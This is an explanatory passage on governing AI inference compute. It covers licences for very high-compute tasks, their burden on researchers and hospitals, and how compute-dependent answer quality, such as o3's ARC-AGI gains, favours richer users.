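A licence required only for tasks above some very high level of compute comes closest to leaving ordinary users unaffected, because people who ask for ordinary answers would never need one. Cloud providers already count tokens for billing, so the extra cost to them should be small.

The burden of wider controls would fall on legitimate heavy users, such as mathematicians, drug researchers and security teams. Waiting weeks for permission could be serious for a hospital trying to trace an outbreak. Governments could reduce the delay with standing licences for universities, hospitals and banks, but large, well-known institutions would probably get them most easily. Licences, like identity checks, would not cover people who run models on their own chips, so governments would also have to limit the size of unlicensed clusters.

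### Better answers for richer users

Ord expects unequal access even if governments impose no controls. Earlier, when models used about the same amount of compute to answer everyone, a student and a bank got much the same service. When a model's ability depends on how much compute it uses to answer, people who can spend more get better answers. Ord notes that OpenAI already charges ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that use the most compute.

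Answers differ less in quality than users differ in spending, at least where each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by about the same amount. On ARC-AGI, ten times the compute raised o3's score by about 5 percentage points, so a hundred times the budget raised it by about 10. That difference may not matter much for homework, but it matters a good deal in a lawsuit or when two teams are looking for the same software flaw.

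Controls that cause a shortage of chips widen this gap, because rich users can outbid poor ones for what is left. A ceiling on compute per task narrows the gap among users below the ceiling, but gives a new advantage to anyone licensed to exceed it. Exempting ordinary use can keep the answer that costs a tenth of a cent available to everyone, but it cannot remove the gap, because a hospital with a difficult case might need the answer that costs $8 and have no budget for it.
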